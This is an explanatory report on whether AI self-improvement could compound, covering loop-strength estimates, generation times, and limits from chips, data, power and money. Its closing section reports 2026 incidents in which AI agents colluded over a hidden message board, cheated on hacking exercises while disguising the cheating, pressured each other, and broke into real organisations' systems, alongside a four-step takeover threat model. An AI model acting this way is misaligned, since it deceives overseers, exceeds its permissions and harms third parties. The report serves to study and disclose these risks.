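The growth rates in the second and third rows come from published studies that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The lower one covers only pretraining, while the higher one covers every stage of making a model. The tenfold rate would put the loop over the threshold only if research inputs no more than tripled. Nobody outside the companies knows how fast spending on AI researchers has grown, and if it has grown very quickly, the return to research is lower.

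The fourfold gain is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. It also estimates only what staff get done, while research needs chips for experiments as well as labour. If labour and chips matter equally, quadrupling labour only doubles research effort, as in the fourth row.

The 6.5 figure is the best measured of the three. It comes from the relationship between models' ECI scores and their training compute, so it assumes that better algorithms help in the same way as more compute. But some algorithms help mainly in very large training runs, and their benefit would shrink if companies stopped doing larger runs.

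### Is the loop getting stronger?

Cunningham and colleagues think self-improvement would feed on itself. They point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

Cotra offers newer evidence by working backwards from METR's estimate. If AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast, because part of the progress comes from growth in training compute, which AI hasn't sped up. If labour and experiments matter equally, that takes four to nine times the labour. Faster progress also uses up a company's easy ideas sooner, so the boost from AI has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra therefore puts the boost needed by November at about tenfold.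 Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about twelvefold.

Going from four to twelve is a large increase in a few months. If the company's models gained seven ECI points in that time, the loop strength comes to 1.0, and if they gained ten, it comes to 0.7. Both are higher than the average of 0.56 since early 2025. But these figures treat all of the reported gain as research effort. If experiments matter as much as labour, as Cotra assumes, the figures fall by half, to 0.5 and about 0.36, compared with 0.28 for the earlier period. This is fairly good evidence that the loop is strengthening, as long as staff exaggerated no more in autumn than in spring, but weak evidence that its strength has reached 1.

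If the acceleration keeps compounding, Cotra's simplest extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Lorica reports that METR found nothing that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year, which gives the extrapolation some support. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check how thorough it was.

### Why Naam's estimate is lower

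Naam estimates that the loop is 5–10 times too weak to sustain itself, which implies a strength of 0.1 to 0.2. A loop with a strength of 0.56 would need to be only 1.8 times as strong to sustain itself. Naam credits the model of Cunningham and colleagues, so the two estimates must use different inputs.

The return to research can't plausibly explain the gap. For it alone to bring the loop down to 0.2, research inputs would have to grow more than twentyfold a year while algorithmic efficiency only tripled. The gap probably comes from the second input, the effect of better AI on research effort. Cunningham and colleagues describe another way to estimate that effect.

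This method uses spending instead of staff opinion. If a company divides its budget sensibly, 10% more of an input that takes up a tenth of the budget should raise research effort by about 1%. Data from 2023 imply that a gain of one ECI point is worth about as much as running 15–30% more copies of a model. Multiplying that percentage by the share of research spending used to run AI researchers gives the percentage increase in research effort per ECI point.

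No company publishes the share. If it is 10%, each ECI point adds 1.5–3% to research effort, and the loop strength is 0.10 to 0.20, almost exactly Naam's range. The whole disagreement could therefore depend on whether we measure AI's contribution by how much researchers say it helps them or by how much companies spend on it.

Staff tend to overestimate how much AI helps, while spending probably understates it because companies need time to adjust their budgets to a tool that keeps improving. A share of spending that grows a hundredfold in six months was surely too low at the start. The true figure for mid-2026 may well lie between 0.1 and 0.56, and either value would leave the loop below the threshold.

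Under the spending method, the loop would reach 1 only if running AI researchers took up between half and all of the research budget. Naam's figure is for a loop in which AI is a small part of research, so it could quickly become out of date if companies hand most of the work to AI.

### If AI did all the research

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, considers what happens once AI can do every part of AI research. It assumes that the amount of hardware stays fixed from then on, to exclude the chip industry's effects.

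Eth and Davidson illustrate how self-improvement could feed on itself by imagining AI researchers that each write one paper a month. The first works alone and needs two papers to double its efficiency. The same hardware can then run two researchers, then four after the next doubling, and so on.

| | Papers needed for each doubling | Months for each doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Fizzle | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
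| Explosion | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases. In the fizzle, each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, so it takes longer even with twice as many researchers. In the explosion, each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers, so the doublings come faster and faster, and their number would become infinite after eight months.

To find out which case is more realistic, Eth and Davidson use estimates of the return to research in several fields. The central estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. For computer chess it is 0.8, for linear programming 1.1, and for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem 3.5. Preliminary work suggested that the return for language models was at least as high as for image recognition. With a return of 1.4, each doubling takes 82% as long as the one before. If the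 first takes a month, the calculation gives infinitely many doublings in less than six months.

These estimates measure research effort by the number of researchers, which is a serious weakness because the researchers' supply of chips was growing at the same time. If labour and experiments matter equally and both grew at the same rate, a return of 1.4 for the two together is only 0.7 for labour alone. With that return, self-improvement would slow down if the number of experiments stayed fixed.

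Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed set of chips can run more and more of them. That could restore the return to 1.4, provided that small experiments are enough to show what will work in a large model.

AI software could improve dramatically even if each doubling took longer than the last. In their example of a return of 0.7, the first doubling takes a month and the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. The software would become about 30 times better in about ten months, starting from a point where AI could already do all the research.

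An acceleration could also start and then stop. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and expect AI to help with some parts of training more than others. If two processes each account for half the cost of training a model and AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost falls by almost half. Progress then ends unless AI also improves the other process. The spurt could also be confined to work that a computer can check, such as mathematics and coding, with little improvement in judgement.

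Other feedback loops would add to the one in the calculation. Cheaper ways of running models let a company run more AI researchers, though this loop seems weak for now, because the agents' gains in the NanoGPT contest levelled off after a few thousand dollars. AI can also earn money that pays for more chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes a software loop, a loop that also improves chip technology, and a full-stack loop that involves the wider industrial base. The loops that depend on factories would probably be slower, since companies have to build things before they benefit.

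### Why singular growth needs ever-shorter generations

The equations so far assume that an improvement in AI speeds up research immediately. In practice, the company first has to train and test the successor, and this delay is called the generation time.

Ord compares the process to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away. The volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second long, because that is how long the sound takes to travel. In AI the steps may last months, and they change the mathematics. Ord proves that singular growth occurs only if two conditions both hold:

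- The generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many generations fit in before some date.
- Capability grows without limit over those generations.

Capability passes every level before a given date if infinitely many generations fit in before then and capability grows without limit across them. Both conditions are necessary. If only finitely many generations fit in, and each adds a finite amount, capability is still finite on that date, however large the gains. If capability has a ceiling, faster generations can't take it past that ceiling.

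Solomonoff's example, in which AI researchers keep doubling their own speed, meets both conditions, because the generations take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... = 4 years in total. Adding the same small amount to capability in each generation would also be enough, as long as the generations shortened on this schedule.

Now suppose that each generation lasts two years divided by its number in the series, so they last 2, 1, ⅔ and ½ years, and so on. These times also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit. Three generations finish within four years and about 12,000 within 20, but infinitely many never finish within any finite period. Both series begin with two years and then one, so someone who had seen only the first two generations couldn't tell which process was under way.

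Ord thinks generation times almost certainly can't approach zero. A successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades to design, and a better pretraining method takes months. An agent can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but it would soon run out of improvements if the model underneath stayed the same.

If each generation must take at least some minimum time, speed can't become infinite in a finite time, but it can still grow fast. With a minimum of one month in Solomonoff's example, the first five generations would last 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. After that, speed would double every month, a 4,096-fold increase each year.

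Ord gives another example, in which capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, then 30%, and so on. After 12 months, capability has grown about 310-fold and its growth rate is still rising, but it never becomes infinite. In the simple power equation, every process that grows faster than exponentially ends in a singularity. Once Ord includes the generation time, the normal case is growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite.

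Ord's theorem therefore counts against singular growth, which hardly anyone expected literally, but gives little reason to doubt an intelligence explosion. He expects roughly that growth will speed up as AI replaces human labour, settle into a much faster exponential once the generations can't get any shorter, and then level off as it approaches some limit.

The theorem suggests that setting a minimum time between generations is a practical way to slow the process. Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for capabilities research sets such a minimum. The wait is short, since it would allow up to 26 generations a year, but a company or a regulator could lengthen it.

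### A reproduction number for AI

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research, similar to the one used for epidemics. This number is the boost an improvement gives to later research, divided by how much harder the improvement makes further progress. An epidemic grows if each infected person infects more than one other on average. Similarly, the effects of a small improvement grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1, and fade if it is below 1.

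Burtsev counts only the part of the boost that remains after testing, training and the other steps between an idea and a working model. Suppose an improvement could make later research 20% more productive, but half of that benefit is lost along the way and further progress becomes 12% harder. The reproduction number is then 10 ÷ 12, or 0.83. If the company organised its work better and kept 70% of the benefit, the number would be 14 ÷ 12, or 1.17, which is above the threshold of 1 even though its models would be no more intelligent.

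In the simplest version of Burtsev's model, more money, staff or chips speed up progress without changing the reproduction number. Rapid progress therefore doesn't prove that self-improvement is running away, and a process whose reproduction number has only just passed 1 may look like ordinary progress for some time. The length of the development cycle also limits the speed. If the reproduction number is 2 and a cycle takes six months, the extra effect can double at most once every six months, however much research the company does.

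The reproduction number can rise above 1 and fall again, because a research approach eventually runs out of improvements and a new one may start another burst. Companies can also exceed 1 together when none does alone. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, and each adds 0.4 at the other through publications, staff moves or copied methods. Their combined number is 1.1, so improvements would compound across the industry even though measurements inside either company would find only 0.7, which is too low for improvements to compound there.

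### What would show that the threshold has been crossed

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's own threshold for automated research. But a single doubling would meet that threshold even if no more followed, so crossing it would not show that self-improvement feeds on itself.

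An AI company could run a trial to measure directly whether its new model speeds up research more than the previous one. It would randomly give some research teams the new model and others the previous one, with equal staff and equal chips for experiments. Researchers who didn't know which team had which model would then judge how much useful work each team had done.

If the new model were two ECI points better and the other two inputs kept their current values, teams using it would need to do at least 36% more research for the loop strength to reach 1. A 40% gain would give a loop strength of 1.09, and a 20% gain would give 0.59. The trial would have to be large enough to distinguish a 40% gain from a 20% gain, which is difficult when the output is research.

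The company would also have to measure the return to research again, using its own figures for algorithmic efficiency and spending on staff, experiments and AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an easy way to find out how much a shortage of chips holds research back. A company could ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

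A single result above 1 could be the start of a growth spurt that soon ends. Results above 1 for several models in a row would be much stronger evidence, especially if the generation time was still falling. Ord suggests requiring frontier companies to report their generation times for both pretraining and post-training. He also warns that no measurement over a limited period can prove that growth will or won't run away, because that depends on what happens at capability levels no model has yet reached.

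The companies would need to start these trials before the loop reached 1 and repeat them with every new model. If they waited for a clear bend in the capability charts, the loop might have passed 1 several model generations earlier.

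## Limits from computing power, data and money, and what economic figures show

Even if improvements in AI began to compound, a shortage of chips, data, electricity or money could slow research. How much a chip shortage would slow it depends on how much of AI's progress has come from using more computing power rather than from using it better.

### More computing or better methods

Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues. Better methods have also cut the compute needed for a given result. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that this requirement halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year. It concluded that extra compute had still contributed more to progress than better methods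 had.

Anson Ho, who led that study, now thinks the efficiency gain is about tenfold a year once post-training is included, and gives a range of 2 to 50 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Gains in compute and efficiency multiply, so the higher estimate gives efficiency a larger share of the combined growth. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, efficiency accounts for 42% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale when it grows threefold a year, and 60% when it grows tenfold.

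The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Ho's threefold figure covers only pretraining, and outsiders have little data on how much compute companies use for post-training. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives an even higher estimate, but for the compute needed to match what other developers have already achieved. Catching up is easier because a developer can train a small model on a larger one's answers. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of that model's training compute. This method doesn't help a company that is already ahead of everyone else.

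There are also few data points on training efficiency, so a single pair of models can distort an estimate of how fast it improves. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from those two models alone would imply that efficiency improves about 244 million-fold (5¹²) a year.

Much of the gain may not come from new algorithms. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for a 22,000-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023 by training small models with and without the main innovations. They could explain less than a hundredfold improvement at that scale. Most of the rest seems to come from a few innovations that help more as training runs get larger. For example, a modern transformer was about 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations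 and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. However, the researchers had to extrapolate across five orders of magnitude to reach the scale of real models.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested another explanation. They trained small models with every combination of each year's public data and each year's published training recipe. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The combined gain was 44-fold, or only about 1.9-fold a year. Patel and Han warn that careful data selection may matter less for large models, and that the main benefit of better recipes was to make very large training runs possible.

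### Kaplan's account

In December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. According to a Chinese report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan wrote that most of the recent growth in capability has come from better algorithms. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

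Kaplan's figure of about 10²⁶ operations is surprisingly low. By outside estimates, training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If the largest training runs had kept growing 4.5-fold a year, they would have reached about 1.8 × 10²⁷ by 2026, or 18 times Kaplan's figure.

Kaplan also compared the losses OpenAI had published for its models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

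| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models predict text almost equally well, yet o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards a model for good results (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower.

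Kaplan still considers computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since companies need it for experiments, synthetic data (AI-generated training material) and reinforcement learning. His account therefore suggests that the size of a single training run is a less important limit, but that the total supply of chips still matters.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years. This could be a sign that AI is already speeding up research. Forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes a more mundane explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and when it solved the problem, two years of human research took effect at once. This fits with what Mowshowitz (2026) observed in *OpenAI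 Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training. If gw is right, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has finished applying that research.

### Chips for experiments

Companies use most of their research computing to find out what works. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into the final training of models it released, while the rest went into experiments and other training runs. AI agents might design a thousand experiments overnight, but the company would still need chips to run them.

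How far extra research labour can make up for a shortage of chips depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose AI multiplies research labour by 100 while the supply of chips stays fixed, and the two inputs start out equally important. With an elasticity of zero, the extra labour adds nothing. With an elasticity of 1, research effort rises tenfold, and with an elasticity of 2, about thirtyfold.

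In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu used AI companies' spending, wages and computing costs to try to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and chips, which measures how easily one can replace the other. Their basic model implied that labour can readily replace chips. But when they allowed for experiments growing along with frontier models, the elasticity was near zero, which implies that labour can barely replace chips. They can't tell from their data which version is right, and Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

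The disagreement is mostly about whether small experiments are enough. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. On the other side, Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human experts in the TasteVal tests with less than half the chip time. This is direct evidence that better judgement can replace chips, though only in small projects.

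A shortage of chips could also hold research back if the best new methods help only in ever-larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest. AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips would then find fewer improvements than the historical record implies. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this but expects the effect to be small. He imagines a method that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient in one of 10²⁵. A company that compared its methods over many years would credit its researchers with gains that came from scale. Davidson guesses that companies make the comparison every few months, too short a time for their training runs to grow much, so their figures would be nearly right.

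Cunningham and colleagues add that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because they expected to have more compute each year. If their compute had been fixed, they would have had more reason to look for methods that don't need more of it. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it at a frontier company.

Even forecasters who expect an intelligence explosion think chips matter a great deal. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies use no more than 15% of their computing for research on making AI more capable. In their example, a company starts at 64%, so the cap would cut its research computing by about three-quarters. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the explosion by a year. If so, a severe chip shortage would also delay the explosion but not prevent it.

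### Training data

Developers already train on scrapes of the whole public internet, and the supply of human-written text grows far more slowly than training runs do. If synthetic data can't fill the gap, Patel and Han think the main source of pretraining progress will stall, though they have no particular reason to expect a stall.

Synthetic data works best where a computer can check it. An AI system can write millions of mathematics problems, attempt them all and keep only the correct solutions for training. Companies also build reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated settings where an AI system practises tasks and is scored automatically. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that AI companies' spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year. It adds that some people guess generating data takes about a fifth of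 the companies' computing power.

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, thinks the need for data will slow even the automation of AI research. Much of what researchers know, such as how to run an enormous computing cluster or coordinate dozens of projects, comes from experience and hasn't been written down. He expects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated the job, collecting enough recordings would take months and the first attempt to learn from them would fail. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for frontier developers, says the supply of human experts already limits his work.

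Davidson replies that people learn new skills from a tiny fraction of the data AI needs, so a much more efficient way of learning must be possible. He expects automated researchers to find it quickly. Human learning does show that it is possible, but it could still be hard to discover, and Reed thinks automated researchers will be weakest at finding new approaches of this kind.

Patel and Han mention the more modest possibility that agents could improve data by trying different collections of text and measuring the results, which is how many past improvements were made. A shortage of data therefore seems more likely to make progress uneven than to stop it. Mathematics and coding could keep improving quickly while skills that depend on unrecorded experience fall behind.

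### Electricity and local opposition

Chips need electricity, and power stations and grid connections can take years to build. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, if chips did 40% more arithmetic per unit of electricity each year, AI's demand for electricity would grow about 2.4-fold a year, or roughly thirtyfold in four years. No large grid could keep up with that for long, so computing capacity would have to grow more slowly unless chip efficiency improved much faster.

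Residents can also block construction. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion, only about a fifth of what America invests in computing equipment each year. A company that loses one site can often build elsewhere.

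A shortage of electricity would also leave existing chips running, so it could stop computing power from growing without stopping AI systems from improving their own software.

### How long investment can outgrow the economy

Money could run short too. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) puts American investment in computing equipment at about $400 billion a year, nearly triple its 2023 level, which means it grew roughly 40% a year.

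At that rate, the total would reach about $2.2 trillion in 2031, or 7% of what the American economy now produces in a year. If growth sped up to 80% a year, the total would reach about $7.6 trillion, or a quarter of current annual output. The companies would have to find someone willing to fund this spending long before it reached that level.

Optimists reply that better AI will pay for more chips. AI companies' revenue has been roughly tripling each year, according to Cunningham and colleagues, although outside investors still finance most of their spending. If AI made the whole economy grow much faster, investment could keep growing too. But that faster growth would have to start before the money ran short, and investors would have to believe beforehand that it was coming.

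Even if AI doesn't transform the economy, investment could therefore keep growing at its recent rate until the end of 2031, but not for decades. Much faster growth would reach the limit sooner. If AI takes over enough of the research while computing power is still growing fast, the software could keep improving after money runs short. Otherwise, progress will probably slow.

### Nordhaus's tests

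If a singularity were under way across the economy, it should show up in economic statistics. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, which the economist William Nordhaus first circulated in 2015 and published in 2021, sets out what to look for. By "singularity" he meant a point after which advances in computing make economic growth accelerate sharply.

In his analysis, the outcome depends mainly on whether information technology can replace other inputs. Suppose a product takes an hour of computing and an hour of manual work, and each costs $10. If computing becomes free but people still have to do the manual work, the cost falls from $20 to $10 and stops there. If computers and the machines they control can do the manual work too, the cost can keep falling as computing improves.

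If the second case applied to the whole economy, productivity growth should speed up. A rising share of income should go to the owners of capital, such as machines and software, instead of to workers, and information technology should make up a growing share of that capital. Nordhaus checked these and other indicators against historical data. Some had moved slowly in the predicted direction, but productivity growth had not accelerated.

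*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) summarises Nordhaus as concluding that economic growth of 20% a year is a century or more away. At that rate, an economy doubles in less than four years. An earlier paper, *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020), points out that Nordhaus didn't distinguish growth that becomes infinite within a finite time from growth that only keeps accelerating.

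The tests are good at detecting a transformation that has begun but much worse at predicting one. Nordhaus's data come from decades when computers could replace people in only a limited range of jobs, and the disputed claim is that AI will remove that limit. Economists have shown in a range of models that growth could explode if capital could replace labour generally.

### The economy in 2026

Growth figures had shown no such acceleration by August 2026. Epoch AI describes the AI boom's measured effect on growth in America's gross domestic product (GDP) as modest, despite the investment. The usual explanation is that companies import much of the equipment, and statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP.

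Slashdot's *Without Data Centers, GDP Growth Was 0.1% in the First Half* reports economist Jason Furman's finding that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American growth in the first half of 2025. That figure counts the full value of the equipment companies bought, including imports, so it can't show how much smaller the economy would have been without the boom.

Nvidia designs its chips in America, but other companies make them abroad, and Epoch AI calculates that official statistics leave out much of the value of the design work. Correcting this would add about 0.3 percentage points to annual GDP growth. That is a large correction for economic statistics, but growth would still be far below 20%.

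Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three years.

### Why a take-off might not show up

AI output can grow very quickly while GDP barely changes. The economists Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey put American AI production at about $250 billion in 2025, less than 1% of GDP, according to Marginal Revolution's *AI in gdp* (2026). They estimate that it was growing by roughly 2,600% a year after adjusting for quality. This growth barely shows in GDP because the statistics mainly record dollars spent, while each dollar buys more computing as chips and algorithms become more efficient, according to Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026).

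Suppose a company spends $1 million on AI in each of two years, but that money buys 27 times as much AI in the second. The company is probably better off, but not 27 times better off, because it will already have used AI for the most valuable tasks.

The benefits of an earlier technology were also slow to appear in economic figures. SemiAnalysis' *AI Dark Output* notes that in the 1980s and 1990s, economists could hardly find the benefits of computers in national statistics, and that Robert Solow joked about seeing computers everywhere except in the productivity figures.

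A take-off in AI research could be even harder to see. If agents inside one company tripled the pace of its research, statisticians would record the chips and salaries but not the unreleased models. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely to accelerate first in a narrow set of skills, such as coding and improving algorithms, than in all the skills the economy needs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption, which would further delay any effect on economic figures. Good suggested in 1959 that a machine might not be very useful until it was close to the critical point, so there might be little warning.

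Today's economic figures are strong evidence that the economy is not in a singularity, but only weak evidence that AI companies are not approaching an intelligence explosion.

A limit on that process would appear first in the companies' own records. AI would keep adding research labour, but the time it takes to halve the compute needed for a given level of performance would stop getting shorter, or start getting longer. To find out what was limiting progress, a company could give some teams more chips, others more data and others more agents. If only the teams with more chips sped up, chips would be the limit.

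## Whether AI systems escape human control

A shortage of chips or money could slow the next generation of AI, but it would do nothing to control the models that already exist. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all found that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. None of these break-ins came close to a takeover, for which an AI system, or a group of them, would need to do four things at once:

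1. break into computers and stay there
2. act against the instructions or wishes of the people responsible for it
3. hide what it is doing for long enough to matter
4. keep what it has gained once people notice and fight back.

Researchers can test these separately, and so far they have much more evidence of the first two than of the last two.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, while working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. In each exercise, an agent had to attack a practice program and retrieve a piece of secret data as proof. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to see what the models could do, but had meant to keep the agents offline and apart from one another. The two main accounts are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’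 behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

On 8 July, agents that were stuck on their exercises began leaving messages for each other in a shared software store. Around 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there in five days. Within hours they had found a way to cheat, but they had read that the scorer would also check how they got their answers, so they spent most of their effort on making the cheating look legitimate. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face. METR found that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, although early reports had suggested that they wanted the solutions. The attack did not help them, because OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent got its answer.

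Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One described it as "arguably unauthorized" but thought it might lead to a solution. When another hesitated, a fellow agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. OpenAI cites this exchange as an example of how agents could manipulate one another.

Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 on the board were at most about 6% of the total. The rest either behaved better or had no opportunity to misbehave. Faulty exercises explain much of the difference between the two groups. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and some were impossible by mistake. Those 198 made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the board.

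The faulty exercises were only part of the cause. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication and attempts to probe the limits of the test environment had both become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. Training had rewarded some of this behaviour, so fixing the exercises would have removed the occasion for it but left the tendency in place.

Three METR investigators spent six days at OpenAI conducting an independent investigation. They relied on "often-unreliable" AI agents to read most of the records. They could not run the main model themselves, and they did not examine whether the agents involved in the incident would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

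### Break-ins by Claude and other models

Anthropic then searched its own records and disclosed three break-ins in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It later found a fourth, and a scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. All four happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

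| Model | What it did | How it described its surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | A simulation, despite strong evidence that they were real |
| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated organisations' accounts | A copy of the whole internet, until it realised its mistake and stopped |
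| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's, and deleted records | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into other organisations' systems after it failed to abort its task | Not yet studied in depth |

In July Anthropic said the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It withdrew that explanation in September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic instead blamed recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

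The researchers tested this by restarting Mythos 5 from various points in the record and changing the evidence it received. Stronger signs that the internet was real made it more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 was much less likely to continue when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal research model had stopped on its own, but it continued in most reruns, so Anthropic may have been lucky.

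The cases therefore differ in intent. Opus 4.7 made a careless assumption about what it was allowed to do, while Mythos 5 behaved as if its permissions hardly mattered. Many of OpenAI's agents recognised that they were going too far. But Anthropic found no sign that Claude had pursued goals beyond its exercises, worked with other agents or tried to conceal its actions.

In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos sees these incidents mainly as failures of containment and argues that long-established security practices still decide the outcome. Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented its four incidents. This explanation fits OpenAI's agents less well, because they broke through their isolation, and it doesn't fit an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in August at all. AISI had deliberately given Mythos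 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Meta and Google confirmed similar cases, reported in CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). These cases show that the problem isn't limited to one company's training methods. But investigators can't tell from a break-in alone whether the model was reckless or the test was badly set up. They also need to see the model's reasoning and be able to rerun the model.

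### How well models can break in and stay in

The best test of hacking ability is Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI spent five months building. It follows many standard defensive practices and has no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of those OpenAI models compromised the network without human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the detailed results:

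| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A model with an 80% success rate would win 12 times in a row about 7% of the time, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate under these conditions is probably higher than 80%. Progress has also been fast. In April, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an easier range, a small and weakly defended network, and it succeeded in only three of ten attempts.

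The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards against hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Real companies often have people and software looking for intruders, and a model that sets off an alarm may lose its access.

AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for hacking. OpenAI says a model can earn this rating by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. GPT-6 Astra still has clear limits. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, tested whether the model could find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved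 any of the "Elite" ones.

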